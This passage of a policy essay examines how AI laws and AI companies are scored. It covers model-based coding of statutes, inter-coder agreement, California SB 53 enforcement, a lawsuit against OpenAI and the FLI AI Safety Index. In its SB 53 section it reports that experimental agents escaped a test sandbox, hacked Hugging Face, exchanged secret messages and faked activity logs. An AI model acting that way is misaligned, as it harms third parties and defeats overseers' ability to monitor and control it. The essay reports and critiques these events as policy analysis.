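| GPT-5.2 | 62.75 | 45 |
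| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.75 | 53.75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.5 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 50 | 37.5 |
| Embedding method | 55.28 | 60.69 |

All six models scored SB 53 higher on safety than on any other subject, and all six scored it above Colorado's Act, whereas the embedding method ranked Colorado's Act higher. But the models' scores for SB 53 ranged from 50 to almost 79, and its lead over Colorado's Act ranged from 7 points to 35. A publisher that used one model for California's law and another for Colorado's could reverse the order, because Claude's score for Colorado's Act is higher than DeepSeek's for SB 53.

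Part of the spread probably comes from the scale, whose top mark combines how central a subject is to the law with whether the duty is enforceable. SB 53's whistleblower protection is enforceable (an employee who wins a case can recover legal fees), but it is hardly the law's central focus. One careful coder could give it 100 and another 50, and the instructions would not settle which score is right.

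The prompt also fits at most 35,000 characters of the bill, very roughly a dozen pages. The EU's AI Act is many times longer. If a user pastes in only the beginning of a long law, the model's input leaves out the end, where drafters often put the penalties. The whistleblower protections in SB 53 also come near the end.

Enforcement gets little attention elsewhere in the rubric. Only antitrust has a separate item, worth 20%, for public agencies' capacity to enforce the law. The paper's reason is that antitrust law works mainly by punishing conduct after the fact, whereas safety regimes rely on rules set in advance. That is a doubtful reason to leave the item out of safety, because someone still has to check that companies follow rules set in advance, and SB 53 depends on the attorney general to seek penalties after a violation. One expert the team interviewed suggested adding an enforcement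 item to every rubric.

The essay *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* scores 21 AI governance instruments from 0 to 3 on each of 29 types of risk. It takes a stricter approach, reserving the top mark for instruments with enforcement mechanisms, and the average score is only 0.64. But an unenforceable instrument can still get 2 out of 3, and it could get 75 out of 100 on the Harvard prompt and 4 out of 5 on the Stanford formula.

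### Agreement beyond chance

The usual test of coding is to have two people score the same laws separately and see how often they agree. The raw percentage can be flattering, especially for rare provisions. Suppose two coders read 100 bills and record whether each one requires an independent audit:

| | Coder B: audit | Coder B: no audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: audit | 5 | 5 | 10 |
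| Coder A: no audit | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two coders each found audit provisions in ten of the 100 bills, but only five of those bills were the same. They still agreed on 90 bills overall, because both found no audit provision in 85.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this by asking how often the coders would have agreed by luck. If each had picked ten bills at random, both would say "audit" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would say "no audit" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). So chance alone gives 82% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders actually filled:

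kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Researchers often look for 0.7 or 0.8, so 0.44 is poor for a yes-or-no question about a statute. If half the bills had audits, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. Many of the provisions that matter most in frontier AI law are rare, so a publisher that reports only a percentage can make weak coding look strong. (For scores on a scale such as 0 to 5, a weighted version of kappa penalizes a one-point disagreement less than a four-point one.)

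In the main agreement result from Carvão and colleagues, 73 of 91 policies, or 80%, scored highest on the subject under which the team had filed them. If the embedding method used the five subjects about as often as the team did, chance would produce roughly 22% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.75. That is respectable, but the test is much easier than it looks because the team had used the same 91 policies to develop the rubric. The test also covers only a policy's main subject, and a method can correctly classify SB 53 as a safety law without reliably scoring it 50 or 79.

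The average also hides the result for the documents that matter most here, the 20 filed under safety and security. Only nine of them scored highest on safety, and as a group they averaged higher on national security (54.7) than on safety (53.3). The paper argues that the two subjects really do overlap, since cybersecurity belongs to both, and that must be true of some documents. But a method that could not distinguish the two subjects would produce the same pattern. To decide between these explanations, lawyers would have to code the documents independently.

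The team ran a second test on 883 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University. The embedding method and two commercial models put similar numbers of documents under antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy, but differed over safety and national security. Similar totals are weak evidence of agreement, because two coders can each file 100 documents under civil rights and choose different ones. The team compared its results with AGORA's own tags only in a manual spot check.

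AGORA itself relies on people to screen, label and validate each document by a standard process, according to *Introducing AGORA*. Validation means review by a second editor, which takes time. AGORA's entry for the enacted law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, carries a notice that its summary is still waiting for that review. Brown University Data Science Institute (2025), which scores AI bills, acknowledges that individual bias or inconsistency could affect its results, and hopes to recruit enough scorers for several people to review each bill. Both approaches are sensible. Publishers that don't mention bias or inconsistency may well have the same problem.

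### The index of shareholder rights

The best warning about miscoded law comes from finance. In *Law and Finance* (1998), the economists Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny scored how well dozens of countries protected shareholders against company directors. Their "antidirector rights index" gave a point for each of six features of the law, such as letting shareholders vote by mail. Common-law countries, such as Britain and the United States, scored higher than civil-law countries, such as France. Countries with higher scores also tended to have larger stock markets and less concentrated company ownership. More than a hundred later articles used the index.

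In *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (2010), the legal scholar Holger Spamann checked the index's coding. With help from local lawyers, Spamann applied the definitions consistently to the law of 46 of the countries. The scores of 33 countries changed. The correlation between the original and corrected scores was only 0.53, so one set accounts for about 28% of the variation in the other (0.53 squared).

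With the corrected scores, common-law countries no longer had significantly stronger shareholder protection, and the index no longer predicted how stock markets fared. Shareholder law may still matter, because a different index that La Porta and colleagues had by then helped to build, covering rules against self-dealing by company insiders, did predict stock-market outcomes. But a large body of research had relied on the original scores, which were wrong for most of the countries.

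Random mistakes usually make a real relationship harder to see. Here, correcting the mistakes made a relationship disappear, which suggests that the original errors tended to favour the theory. An honest coder who already knows that a country has a thriving stock market may find the generous reading of an ambiguous rule more natural.

AI laws are at least as exposed to this problem. Judging whether a law has "strong, detailed provisions" on human oversight takes more interpretation than checking whether shareholders may vote by mail. Coders also know which laws have a reputation for toughness, so a good precaution is to remove the title, state and sponsor from a bill before anyone codes it. The same precaution is needed when a language model does the coding, since it may have been trained on hundreds of articles calling SB 53 a landmark.

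### What machines can and can't fix

The case for machine coding is still strong. Lawyers are slow and expensive, and the backlog is large. The Harvard team could run its method on 883 documents, and it describes a project by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University that analysed 1,804 bills to find which copied language from others. A publisher could rescore a bill overnight after each amendment, which would have caught the loss of SB 53's audits. Outsiders can also check machine coding more easily than a human's judgement. The Harvard code is public, and anyone who dislikes the weights can change them and run it again.

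Automated scoring is also easier to repeat than human coding, since few coders would agree to read the same statute ten times. The embedding method should give the same number every time for the same text and settings. Language models can vary from run to run, but a publisher can fix the model and prompt, run it several times and report the spread.

But a machine can repeat a mistake just as reliably. If Claude Opus 4.1 scored the July draft of SB 53 a thousand times, it might give points for the audits every time, and every score would be wrong about California law. The embedding method will place Colorado's Act above SB 53 on safety every time it is run. Agreement between different models is somewhat better evidence, but models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes.

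Newer models will probably misread statutes less often than the ones in these studies. That would help with difficult legal language, but not with a superseded draft, a law cut off after 35,000 characters or a scale that confuses importance with enforceability. To find out how well a model codes, a publisher needs a set of laws that experienced lawyers have coded independently, with the disagreements resolved and written down, and then a comparison item by item. The Harvard study compares the commercial models with its own embedding method instead. It favours that method for formal scoring partly because its scores are spread more evenly across subjects, but an even spread isn't evidence of accuracy. (Its public website, which is only a demonstration, uses commercial models.)

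Until such tests exist, the most useful thing a machine can provide with a score is probably the passage the score is based on. Policy analysts interviewed by the Harvard team asked for this, and the prototype now links provisions to lines of the rubric. A lawyer can check a quoted passage against the enacted statute in a few minutes. Anyone who had checked the Stanford scores this way after SB 53 was signed would have found that the audit requirement was no longer in the law.

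## Whether laws that score well work in practice

Checking a score against the statute can confirm that a law contains a duty, but not that companies comply with it, that officials enforce it, or that compliance makes people safer. A clause that earns full points can still fail because it covers too few companies, because companies ignore it and nobody notices, or because the conduct it requires doesn't prevent the harm.

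### Legal waiting times and real ones

Economists have measured the gap between law and practice in business regulation. Until 2021 the World Bank's *Doing Business* project scored countries on how easy their rules made it to run a company, and many governments changed their rules to climb its ranking. For construction permits, for example, the Bank asked local lawyers and other experts how long a standard, imaginary firm would need to complete every legal step. For its separate Enterprise Surveys, it asked managers of real firms how long they had waited for a permit.

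*How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared the time procedures should take by law with the waits firms reported. Three procedures were similar enough to match: getting a construction permit, getting an operating licence and importing goods. Across countries, the legal times were barely related to the reported waits. Firms usually reported much shorter waits than the law implied (for construction permits, roughly a third of the legal time on average), and the gap was widest where the legal process was slowest. Waits also varied widely among firms in the same country, under the same rules.

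The paper's explanation is that when a weak state has strict rules, a firm's treatment depends on "deals" rather than on the rules. A firm with connections gets its permit in a week, while a firm without them waits for months or pays someone. A government could halve the legally required time and raise its score without changing much for either firm.

The comparison is imperfect because the surveys covered many kinds of firm, whereas *Doing Business* described one, and because firms that never applied for a permit have no waiting time to report. These differences could explain part of the gap in average waits, but probably not why the two measures are almost unrelated.

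California's government is more capable than most of those in the study, and nobody suggests that AI developers bribe its officials. A deal over an AI law would look more respectable than a bribe. For example, a company's lawyers and the state's lawyers might agree on a lenient reading of an ambiguous promise in the company's safety framework, which would not change the statute's score.

### Scores that predict something

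Some scores of laws predict outcomes, and the best examples come from public health. *A New Scale of the U.S. Alcohol Policy Environment and Its Relationship to Binge Drinking* (Naimi, Blanchette, Nelson and colleagues, 2014) scored the 50 states and Washington, DC on 29 alcohol policies for each year from 2000 to 2010. Experts helped rate how effective each policy was and how fully each state had implemented it. The researchers then used each year's scores to predict the share of adults who reported binge drinking in the following year's federal health survey.

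The team tried five ways of combining the 29 policies. Higher scores were associated with less binge drinking under all five, and including the ratings for effectiveness and implementation improved the fit. A follow-up by Xuan, Blanchette, Nelson and colleagues (2015), *The Alcohol Policy Environment and Policy Subgroups as Predictors of Binge Drinking Measures Among US Adults*, found that a score 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% lower odds of binge drinking, after adjustment for other differences. Alcohol taxes and the density of outlets accounted for about half of that association. So a couple of items can account for much of a long rubric's association with an outcome, and a publisher won't know which ones unless it tests its scores against that outcome.

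Europe's Tobacco Control Scale, which Joossens and Raw introduced in *The Tobacco Control Scale* (2006), gives countries up to 100 points, 30 of them for cigarette prices. *Effect of Nationwide Tobacco Control Policies on Smoking Cessation in High and Low Educated Groups in 18 European Countries* (Schaap, Kunst, Leinsalu and colleagues, 2008) compared scores with survey data from more than 100,000 people. A larger share of smokers had quit in countries with higher scores, and price had the strongest association with quitting. *Impact of Tobacco Control Policies on Smoking Prevalence and Quit Ratios in 27 European Union Countries from 2006 to 2014* (Feliu, Filippidis, Joossens and colleagues, 2019) looked at changes over time. Countries with higher scores had lower smoking rates and steeper declines in smoking. The correlations were around 0.4 in size, which leaves most of the variation between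 countries unexplained. Sweden has a low smoking rate partly because many Swedes use snus, a tobacco pouch that goes under the lip.

Gun laws are the hardest of the three cases. Giffords, a US gun-control group, grades each state's gun laws from A to F and publishes the grades beside the states' rates of gun deaths. At the extremes, better grades go with fewer deaths. Massachusetts, which gets grades in the A range, had 3.4 gun deaths per 100,000 people in 2021, and Mississippi, which gets an F, had 33.9. But New Hampshire, which has also received an F, had 8.3, slightly fewer than the 9.0 in California, which has some of the strictest gun laws in the country.

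Fleegler, Lee, Monuteaux and colleagues (2013) tested a similar scorecard from the Brady Campaign in *Firearm Legislation and Firearm-Related Fatalities in the United States*. They gave each state a point for each of 28 laws it had and compared the totals with 121,084 gun deaths from 2007 to 2010. The quarter of states with the most laws had a gun death rate 42% lower than the quarter with the fewest, after adjustment for other differences.

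That doesn't mean the laws prevented 42% of the deaths. A state where few people own guns has fewer gun deaths, and it can pass strict laws more easily because fewer voters object. Adjusting for gun ownership doesn't fully solve the problem, because some laws may save lives by reducing ownership, and the adjustment would hide that effect. The same problem affects comparisons of alcohol and tobacco laws, since a country with few smokers can tax cigarettes more easily.

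A better design follows the same states as their laws change. Schell and colleagues (2020) did this for 1970 to 2016 in *Changes in Firearm Mortality Following the Implementation of State Laws Regulating Firearm Access and Use*. They studied laws on storing guns away from children, carrying concealed guns and using deadly force in self-defence. They estimated that the restrictive combination of the three was associated with 11% fewer gun deaths than the permissive combination. The two studies cover different laws, so 42% and 11% aren't directly comparable, but one would expect a smaller effect if many of the differences between states existed before the laws did.

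### Why frontier AI laws can't be tested this way yet

The public-health studies had many jurisdictions, and outcomes common enough to count. Frontier AI laws have neither:

| Laws | Jurisdictions compared | Period | Outcome | How common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US alcohol policy | 51 | 10 years | Binge drinking | About one adult in six |
| European tobacco control | 27 | 8 years | Smoking | More than one adult in four |
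| US gun laws (Fleegler and colleagues) | 50 | 4 years | Gun deaths | 121,084 |
| US frontier AI laws | 3, of which 1 is in force | 11 months | AI catastrophe | None so far |

Even if more states pass such laws, comparing states would not show whether the laws work, because every state is regulating the same few companies. A beer tax in Utah mostly affects drinking in Utah, but if Illinois's audits make OpenAI's models safer, people in Ohio benefit just as much. A comparison of Illinois and Ohio would then find no effect even if the law worked perfectly.

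The laws also overlap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying law in August 2026. If those companies test their models more carefully in 2027, the cause could be California's law, New York's, the EU's or none of them.

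Comparing the years before and after a law doesn't help much either. AI models are improving so quickly that dangerous incidents could become more common after a law passes even if the law prevents many of them. The confounder in the gun-law comparisons may also bias AI comparisons in the opposite direction. California, the first state to pass a frontier AI law, is home to several of the leading developers, so a simple comparison between states could make it look as if a strict law causes incidents.

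### What ten quiet years would prove

Suppose that under a strict law the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, and that under a lax one it is 2%. Halving the risk would be an enormous achievement. But if the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe is

- strict law: 0.99^10 = 0.90
- lax law: 0.98^10 = 0.82.

A quiet decade is likely under both laws, so it is weak evidence about which was better. If someone starts out thinking a particular law is equally likely to hold the annual risk at 1% or leave it at 2%, ten quiet years would raise their probability that the risk is 1% from 50% to 0.904 / (0.904 + 0.817), or about 52.5%. They would need about 290 quiet years to reach 95%.

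A catastrophe would be more informative, though less than most people would assume. The chance of at least one in a decade is about 10% under the strict law and 18% under the lax one. A decade with a catastrophe would therefore raise the probability that the law was the lax one from 50% to about 66%, which is not enough to conclude that the law failed.

Counting dangerous near misses, which are more frequent than disasters, would show much sooner which of two laws works better. If about 20 happened each year under one law and about 40 under the other, a year or two of reliable counts would usually be enough to tell the laws apart. But these counts help only if preventing near misses also prevents disasters and companies report them consistently. A law that defines incidents broadly will produce more reports than one that defines them narrowly, so a higher count can mean more danger or better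 reporting.

### SB 53's first eleven months

The remaining evidence would have to come from compliance and enforcement. So far only California can provide any, because the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027.

Publishing a safety framework is the easiest SB 53 duty to check, but it is a poor test of the law's effect. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying the companies covered were "basically already doing these things". If they all publish frameworks, the law might have had little to do with it. The bigger change is that large developers now face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for breaking a published promise.

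The first prominent test of that rule came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release (Fortune, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

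Incident reporting under SB 53 faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told an Assembly hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this to the law's high bar for harm and its exclusion of the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. One category in the law, a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls, sounds close to what happened, since the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But the state evidently did not think it applied.

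Incident reporting and transparency was SB 53's highest-scoring safety item on the Harvard rubric's main method, at 62.73 out of 100. The score correctly reflected that the law discusses incident reporting at length, but it could not have shown that the duty would miss the best-known AI safety incident of the law's first year. A careful lawyer might have foreseen the gap, because late amendments had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California Assembly analysis from September 2025.

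The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI developer. A law does need a threshold to spare officials from trivial reports, but this attack, in which hundreds of AI agents targeted another company, was hardly trivial. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the hack would have been covered by SB 1047, his earlier, stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. If he is right, this is rare evidence that a stricter text would have made a practical difference. But Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had good reason to think well of the vetoed bill.

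Nobody outside government can count the reports that companies have filed, because the reports are exempt from California's public-records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The state must publish anonymized totals each year from January 2027, along with totals for whistleblower reports, according to ZwillGen. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

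### The lawsuit against OpenAI

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been more active than the text of SB 53 suggests. In February, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Bonta was building an AI accountability programme. The programme's early work included an investigation, largely unrelated to catastrophic risk, into sexualized images made with the chatbot Grok. After the Hugging Face hack, his office opened a formal investigation of OpenAI and in late September subpoenaed the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

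California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators detailed information about all of those incidents. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

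The front page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. That law may still play a part, because the unfair-competition law lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws. But the most serious enforcement action so far over the safety of frontier models rests mainly on laws that aren't specific to AI, which a scorecard limited to AI statutes would miss.

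California appears not to have fined anyone under SB 53 by early December 2026. That is weak evidence about whether the law works. Companies may be obeying it, or the state may be unable to tell when they break it. The lack of fines might also reflect how little the law makes companies promise.

### A law without a minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation makes that last criticism in its paper. It points out that nothing in SB 53 stops a company from publishing a framework in which it says, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". A company that has promised more can drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. If a company discovers that a model already in use poses a substantial risk of catastrophe, the law does not require it to reduce that risk. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, summed up the law's demands to Fortune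 as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

If this is right, even perfect compliance would be poor evidence of safety. Suppose one company promises 50 safety measures and carries out 48, while another promises two and carries out both. The first is probably safer, but it could be fined for the two it missed, while the second has complied fully. The first company's lawyers would therefore have good reason to recommend promising less, and a scorecard based on compliance rates would also reward doing so.

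Americans for Responsible Innovation presented New York's RAISE Act as the better model before Governor Hochul's amendments removed its deployment ban. METR now describes the RAISE Act as quite similar to SB 53, though the New York law requires more detailed frameworks.

The best reply is that lawmakers don't yet know what the minimum should be. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that acting too early risks entrenching policies that don't work, while waiting leaves society exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by having companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose their reasoning, so that the state learns enough to write better rules later. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, makes a related point in *California's AI law works by staying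 narrow*, which praises the law for leaving "space for experimentation". A fixed list of required tests from 2025 might well be outdated by now.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both call SB 53 a first step, and Americans for Responsible Innovation argued against copying it into federal law, which is much harder to update. The Carnegie report isn't neutral, because one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also helped lead the state-commissioned study that first proposed SB 53's approach.

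The reply does provide a way to test SB 53 without waiting for a catastrophe. If the law exists to produce evidence, it works to the extent that the state learns things it would not otherwise have known. The first year looks poor on that test. The reporting duty did not cover the Hugging Face hack, and the attorney general says even subpoenas have produced little beyond public information. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. These could be valuable, but they are confidential. The Carnegie report itself says California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

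In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*). The law's defenders could fairly say that it is working as planned because experience is leading to stronger rules, but most of that experience came from disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face that SB 53 did not require.

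From 2028, Illinois's yearly audits should provide better evidence of whether companies comply. The auditors must explain any important deviations from the law's framework rules, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of each report within 30 days. For the first time, outsiders will be able to compare what each company promised with what an independent auditor found. They will still have to read the promises, because a company that promises very little could pass every audit.

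## How AI companies are graded

Until the Illinois audits begin, more than a year from now, the public has to rely on outsiders who grade companies from whatever evidence they can find. One such scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reached its fourth edition in July. Grading companies has an advantage over grading laws, because graders can look at what developers do as well as what a statute requires of them. In practice, though, graders mostly see what developers choose to publish.

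### From evidence to grade

The institute picked nine companies, mostly because their models ranked highly on a public leaderboard in April 2026 or had done so before. Its staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety tests, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
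| Safety frameworks | 4 | How well the published framework identifies and limits risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for models' behaviour, voluntary commitments, stance on regulation |

The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Most of what they used was public, such as companies' technical reports, policies, interviews and press coverage. They also sent each company 35 questions on matters companies rarely disclose, such as how they handle whistleblowers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

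All this went into a detailed "grading sheet" for each domain. The entry on bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws, lists Anthropic as paying up to $35,000 for a new technique that universally defeats its model's safeguards. xAI's bounty programme excludes the behaviour of its models. The staff found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

Seven reviewers, a mix of AI researchers and governance specialists, read the sheets and gave each company a letter grade in each domain that matched their own expertise. They didn't assign points to individual facts and could weigh the indicators as they liked, so one reviewer might treat bug bounties as decisive and another might ignore them. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on, with about a third of a point added for a plus or subtracted for a minus), averaged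 the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains.

### The 2026 grades

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
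| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

No company did better than a C+, and none got above a D+ for existential safety. The reviewers thought that even the three leaders had no explicit strategy for controlling AI more capable than people. They also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Axios reported this under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

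The letter grades are less exact than they look. The institute appears to round each score down to the nearest letter grade, so Anthropic gets a C+ for its 2.66, only 0.04 short of a B-, and xAI fails by 0.05. The institute gives OpenAI's 2.28 a C+ in its text but a C in its table. The C is consistent with how the other eight companies were graded, and it would mean that OpenAI has slipped from the C+ it had in the December 2025 edition. The averaging also affects the companies' ranking, especially in the lower half.

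### Absolute standards and expert discretion

The reviewers grade each company against a written description of each letter grade rather than against the other companies. The Future of Life Institute says this keeps expectations the same whatever a company's size or country. Grading this way also makes it possible for every company to fail. A ranking alone would show Anthropic in first place, which a reader might take to mean that Anthropic is safe, but its grade of C+ makes that mistake less likely.

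The descriptions are only a sentence long, however, and some of them combine criteria that a company can meet separately. To earn an A for risk assessment, a company needs state-of-the-art tests with independent review, and its model must also have no potential for serious harm. A developer whose excellent tests showed that its very powerful model could help someone make a biological weapon would therefore not get an A. As models grow more powerful, a company could improve its testing every year and still get no closer to the top grade. The top mark in the Harvard team's rubric had a similar fault.

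The institute let reviewers set their own weights so they could emphasize what they thought most critical. This is reasonable when nobody knows how much a bug bounty is worth compared with a whistleblowing policy. Experts can also notice things that a points system would miss. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is fairly good, for example, but reviewers marked the company down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had written a critical memoir. A checklist that scored only the written policy would have given Meta credit for a protection the reviewers doubted was real.

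But reviewers' discretion makes it hard to tell what a grade means. The institute publishes some of the reviewers' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers agreed that Google DeepMind deserved a C or whether half gave it a B and half a D. Different people also grade different domains, so existential safety may have the lowest grades partly because its reviewers were the strictest. If the same people graded all nine companies in that domain, strict grading would not affect the companies' order within it, but it would weaken the claim that the industry does worse there than in other domains.

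*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), an earlier proposal, acknowledges that many of its criteria are hard to measure objectively, so scores might be inconsistent, and that graders might struggle to tell its six levels of quality apart. The institute's reviewers have 13 levels, counting pluses and minuses. The institute concedes that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments and that discretion is in tension with consistency. It could reduce the problem with little effort by publishing the spread of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

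### Marks for opinions

Four of the ten information-sharing indicators depend on a company's opinions or on its dealings with the institute:

- whether it answered the institute's survey;
- whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it;
- whether its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks;
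- what positions it takes on AI safety laws.

The superintelligence statement is the institute's (FLI's) own, and is described in the grading sheets' entry on Z.ai as "the FLI's superintelligence statement". So companies can earn credit from the institute for supporting its campaign and for filling in its form.

Each of these indicators has some merit. The survey reveals evidence that would otherwise stay private, including details of Google DeepMind's whistleblowing policy. But useful answers already help a company's grades in the domains they concern, so giving separate credit for answering rewards the same act twice.

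Counting the statement makes sense if competition between developers is the main danger, because a company that publicly supports a ban makes it easier for the others to stop. But signing takes little effort. Z.ai is the only one of the nine companies whose chief executive signed, and it has published no safety framework and got an F for existential safety. Someone could also refuse to sign out of concern for safety, perhaps because they expect less careful developers to ignore a ban. Even if they are wrong about the policy, declining to sign doesn't show that their company is careless with its models.

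The case for grading lobbying is stronger, because a developer could run its own laboratory carefully and still make everyone less safe by defeating a law that would have restrained its competitors. But the scale gives top marks for advocating stronger standards, middling marks for neutrality and an F for undermining regulation. This scoring is valid only if the laws in question reduce harm, and nobody can yet show that they do. A company that opposed a safety bill for good reasons, such as bad drafting, would still lose marks.

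Even facts about lobbying require some interpretation. The institute reports that reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, but the sheet they graded from lists OpenAI as having no public stance on the bill. The same sheet describes a letter in which OpenAI urged California to align with federal and global rules instead of adding its own. Careful readers could disagree about whether that letter counts as opposition.

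These two indicators probably move the grades only a little. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators in the domain equally, the survey and the statement together would make up a fifth of the domain score and about 3% of the overall score. But they could easily account for the 0.01 points by which Z.ai finished ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither.

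Content validity is a problem elsewhere in the index too. In the current-harms domain, publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) counts against a company under one indicator, because anyone can then strip out the safeguards, and in its favour under another, because users can run the model without handing over their data. Both effects are real, but the second concerns privacy, and a reader who takes the grade as a measure of protection from dangerous AI would not expect a privacy benefit to offset a safety risk.

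### A rater that campaigns

The Future of Life Institute describes its index as impartial and also says it aims at "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The institute campaigns on the same subject. When it released the grades, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", Axios reported. Some of the index's reviewers also campaign. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth group that advocates AI regulation. David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, called companies' lack of progress "scandalous" on the institute's page announcing the results.

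People with strong views can still be good judges, and people who know enough to grade AI companies usually have opinions about them. The institute also leaves the grading to the panel, which it selected for expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Anthropic would be an odd winner if the institute were simply rewarding allies, because the grading sheets describe the company as arguably "the leading driver of the superintelligence race" and no one in its corporate leadership signed the statement.

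That quotation also shows how the institute can influence the grades. It is a judgment in a document that is supposed to give reviewers the evidence. The institute chooses the indicators, the reviewers and the facts they read, so its views can affect the grades even if nobody there grades a company. The grades are best read as the opinion of well-informed people who think the danger is extreme. Readers who agree about the danger have good reason to take the grades seriously, and others would do better to check the evidence in the sheets before relying on them.

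### When silence looks like danger

The index treats what companies disclose as evidence of what they do, which is a bigger problem than its use of opinion. The Future of Life Institute admits that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety, and that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume official reports are truthful. The index leaves out some important practices, such as how much a company spends on protecting its model weights from theft, because companies so rarely make them public.

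A company that tests its models thoroughly for dangerous abilities but publishes nothing looks the same on public evidence as one that does no tests. Both have "no credible assessment", which is how the institute describes an F. DeepSeek got an F for risk assessment, and its entries under biological, chemical and cyber risk read "Not Mentioned". DeepSeek may do no such testing, but readers can't tell that from the grade.

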